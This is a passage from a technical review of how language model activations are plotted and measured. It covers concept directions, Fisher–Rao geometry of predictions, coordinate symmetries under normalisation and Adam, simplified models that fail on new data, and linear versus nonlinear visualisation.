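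Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method to categories such as animals and tested it on more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular. In its experiments, which used the same code, words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis, though one would expect opposites to have negative values. Made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave the same pattern, and so did word vectors from an untrained model.

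The objection is convincing about the right angles, so they are little evidence that an inner product reflects meaning. But it does not affect another of the 2023 results. For 26 of the 27 concepts, word pairs that were not used to estimate the concept's direction lined up with that direction far better than random pairs did, which would not happen with random word vectors.

### Distance measured by the output

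*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the same group, treats two activations as close if they lead to similar predictions, and shows that the midpoint between them can then be defined in two ways. Suppose that one context gives "Paris" a probability of 89%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 10%, and another swaps the probabilities of the two cities. Halfway between the two final activation vectors, the probabilities are 33%, 33% and 35%, because averaging activations favours words that are plausible in both contexts. Averaging the probabilities gives 45%, 45% and 10%. A linear plot of the activations keeps the first midpoint, but the path of averaged probabilities is usually curved in activation space.

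Gauss's theorem applies directly to distances between predictions. The standard measure is the Fisher–Rao distance, in which a small change in the probabilities *p*ᵢ has length *ds*, where

*ds*² = Σ *dp*ᵢ² / *p*ᵢ

In the coordinates 2√*p*ᵢ, this is Pythagoras's theorem. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the points lie on a sphere of radius 2. With a vocabulary of three words, they cover one eighth of an ordinary sphere. Its Gaussian curvature is ¼, so no flat plot can keep all these distances. Milnor's bound and Petrunin's theorem put the minimum distortion between 1.07 and 1.09. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, the sphere has nearly as many dimensions, and the fact that the page has only two matters far more than the curvature.

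*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared ten models by how they ranked the distances between the same contexts. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between predictions and 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. Some of this difference is expected, since training pushes all the models towards the same predictions.

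For earlier layers, *FishBack* (2026) measures a small change in an activation vector by its effect on the prediction after all the later layers. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) cites a study of GPT-2 that used this kind of measure and found that the effective number of dimensions was a few per cent of the total. Two activations can therefore be far apart in a plot because of differences that hardly affect the next word. Such differences may still matter, because attention also carries information from a token to the predictions for later tokens.

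### What normalisation and training restrict

Fewer coordinate changes are possible if the altered network must remain an ordinary transformer. Rotating all the vectors does not change the root mean square that most transformers divide them by, so the weights of neighbouring layers can compensate for the rotation. The change from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + 3*y*, *y*) changes the lengths of vectors by different factors, and the layers cannot undo it after the division.

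*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) describes which changes remain. Models that only divide by the root mean square allow any rotation or reflection. An older design, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, and allows only rotations and reflections that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that moving this subtraction into neighbouring layers restores the full set. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that if the learned multipliers in the normalisation layers must stay as they are, usually only reorderings and sign changes of the coordinates remain. These changes all preserve distances and angles in the residual stream.

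A change of coordinates can also leave a PCA plot the same but alter how many components a common method counts as meaningful, because the method shuffles each coordinate separately to estimate how much variance would arise by chance. In a test that isolated this effect, Karasan found that a change of coordinates altered this number for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the variances of the components stayed the same.

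Distances are much less reliable inside an attention head. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token by taking their dot product. Doubling one coordinate of every query and halving the same coordinate of every key leaves the dot products unchanged but alters the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues show that the usual method of encoding token positions restricts such changes but still allows some of them. Plots of keys or queries therefore need more caution than plots of the residual stream.

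Training with the widely used method Adam can also favour particular coordinates, because Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Plain gradient descent does not favour any. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. With Adam, the two models in each pair diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine the heads' comparisons differed by 56%. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) links Adam-like methods to extreme values in individual coordinates of the activations. These values nearly disappeared when the researchers ran Adam in rotated coordinates.

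Yao and colleagues accept that the distances in a particular trained network are facts about that network, but argue that a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion should check that the geometry recurs in other training runs.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

A low-dimensional view can also leave out something the model needs, even if it seems to explain everything the model does. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by running models on the simplified vectors. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in balanced sequences, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. They then projected the second layer's keys and queries onto a few leading directions, found by a method closely related to PCA.

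With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed at depths of 11 and 12 in cases the original handled correctly. The leading directions captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed finer ones necessary for unfamiliar sequences.

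Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the best-matching bracket, the simplified model behaved like the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

A similar gap appeared in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and simplifying their attention heads changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one head left 75% of the correct predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap.

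All these models were small, and the leading directions were computed only from familiar data. Including unfamiliar data might narrow the gap, but the leading directions could still omit a feature that adds little variance. A plot that accounts for most of the variance on one dataset is therefore not a safe basis for predicting the model's behavior on another.

### Moving linear views

PCA gives one fixed view of the data, while the Grand Tour rotates the data smoothly through many dimensions and shows a linear projection at every moment, so the viewer eventually sees the data from all sides. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* applies it to image classifiers that output ten probabilities, one per class. An image that gets a probability of 1 for one class lies at one of ten equidistant corners, so with equal numbers of images per class, the first two principal components are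 hardly better than the third.

The article mainly argues that small changes in the data should cause small changes in the picture, and large changes should cause large ones. Linear views do this for any change they do not hide. They also keep mixtures readable, because an image with a probability of ½ for each of two classes always lies halfway between their corners, and one split equally among three classes lies at the centre of their triangle.

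In a classifier of clothing, images of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay mostly along two edges of the triangle. The network confused sneakers with sandals and with boots, but rarely sandals with boots. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which indicates confusion among all three. For the footwear, t-SNE split the classes incorrectly, and UMAP did not distinguish three-way confusion from several two-way confusions. The researchers found the linear views by dragging the corners. Dragging also lets a user move the other seven corners away, since a mixture of other classes could otherwise land inside the triangle.

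Rotating a layer's coordinates does not change the set of views in a Grand Tour, and rotation is exactly the freedom that normalisation leaves in the residual stream. But random views become much less useful as the number of dimensions grows. A random view shows a given direction at about 45% of its true length in 10 dimensions, and at about 2% in 4,096. A tour of language model activations therefore needs to start from a smaller subspace, such as one containing several known concept directions.

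### When the structure is not linear

Some groups are distinct even though no linear projection can separate them. Suppose one group is a tight cluster at the centre of a hollow sphere formed by the other. Each point of the cluster lies on a line between two points of the sphere, and a linear projection keeps it between them, so the cluster always lands inside the sphere's projection. A flat plot is even less informative when the sphere is in 100 dimensions, because the sphere's points typically land within about 14% of its radius from the centre and look like a cluster themselves.

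t-SNE or UMAP can draw the two groups apart because their points have different neighbours, though the plot may lose the nesting, as UMAP's plot of the five nested spheres did. A simpler nonlinear plot uses each point's distance from the centre as an axis, which separates the groups exactly. This requires the researcher to suspect the shape in advance, whereas t-SNE and UMAP can suggest groups that nobody was looking for. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* accepts that these methods can be the better choice for finding clusters. Ning and colleagues note that linear features make reduced plots more reliable, but that much of what transformers do is highly nonlinear.

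A structure that a PCA plot fails to show may still be linear, as with the carries in the study of addition. A better test is to fit a linear classifier and a small neural network to the original vectors and compare them on new data. If only the neural network succeeds, a nonlinear plot is worth trying.
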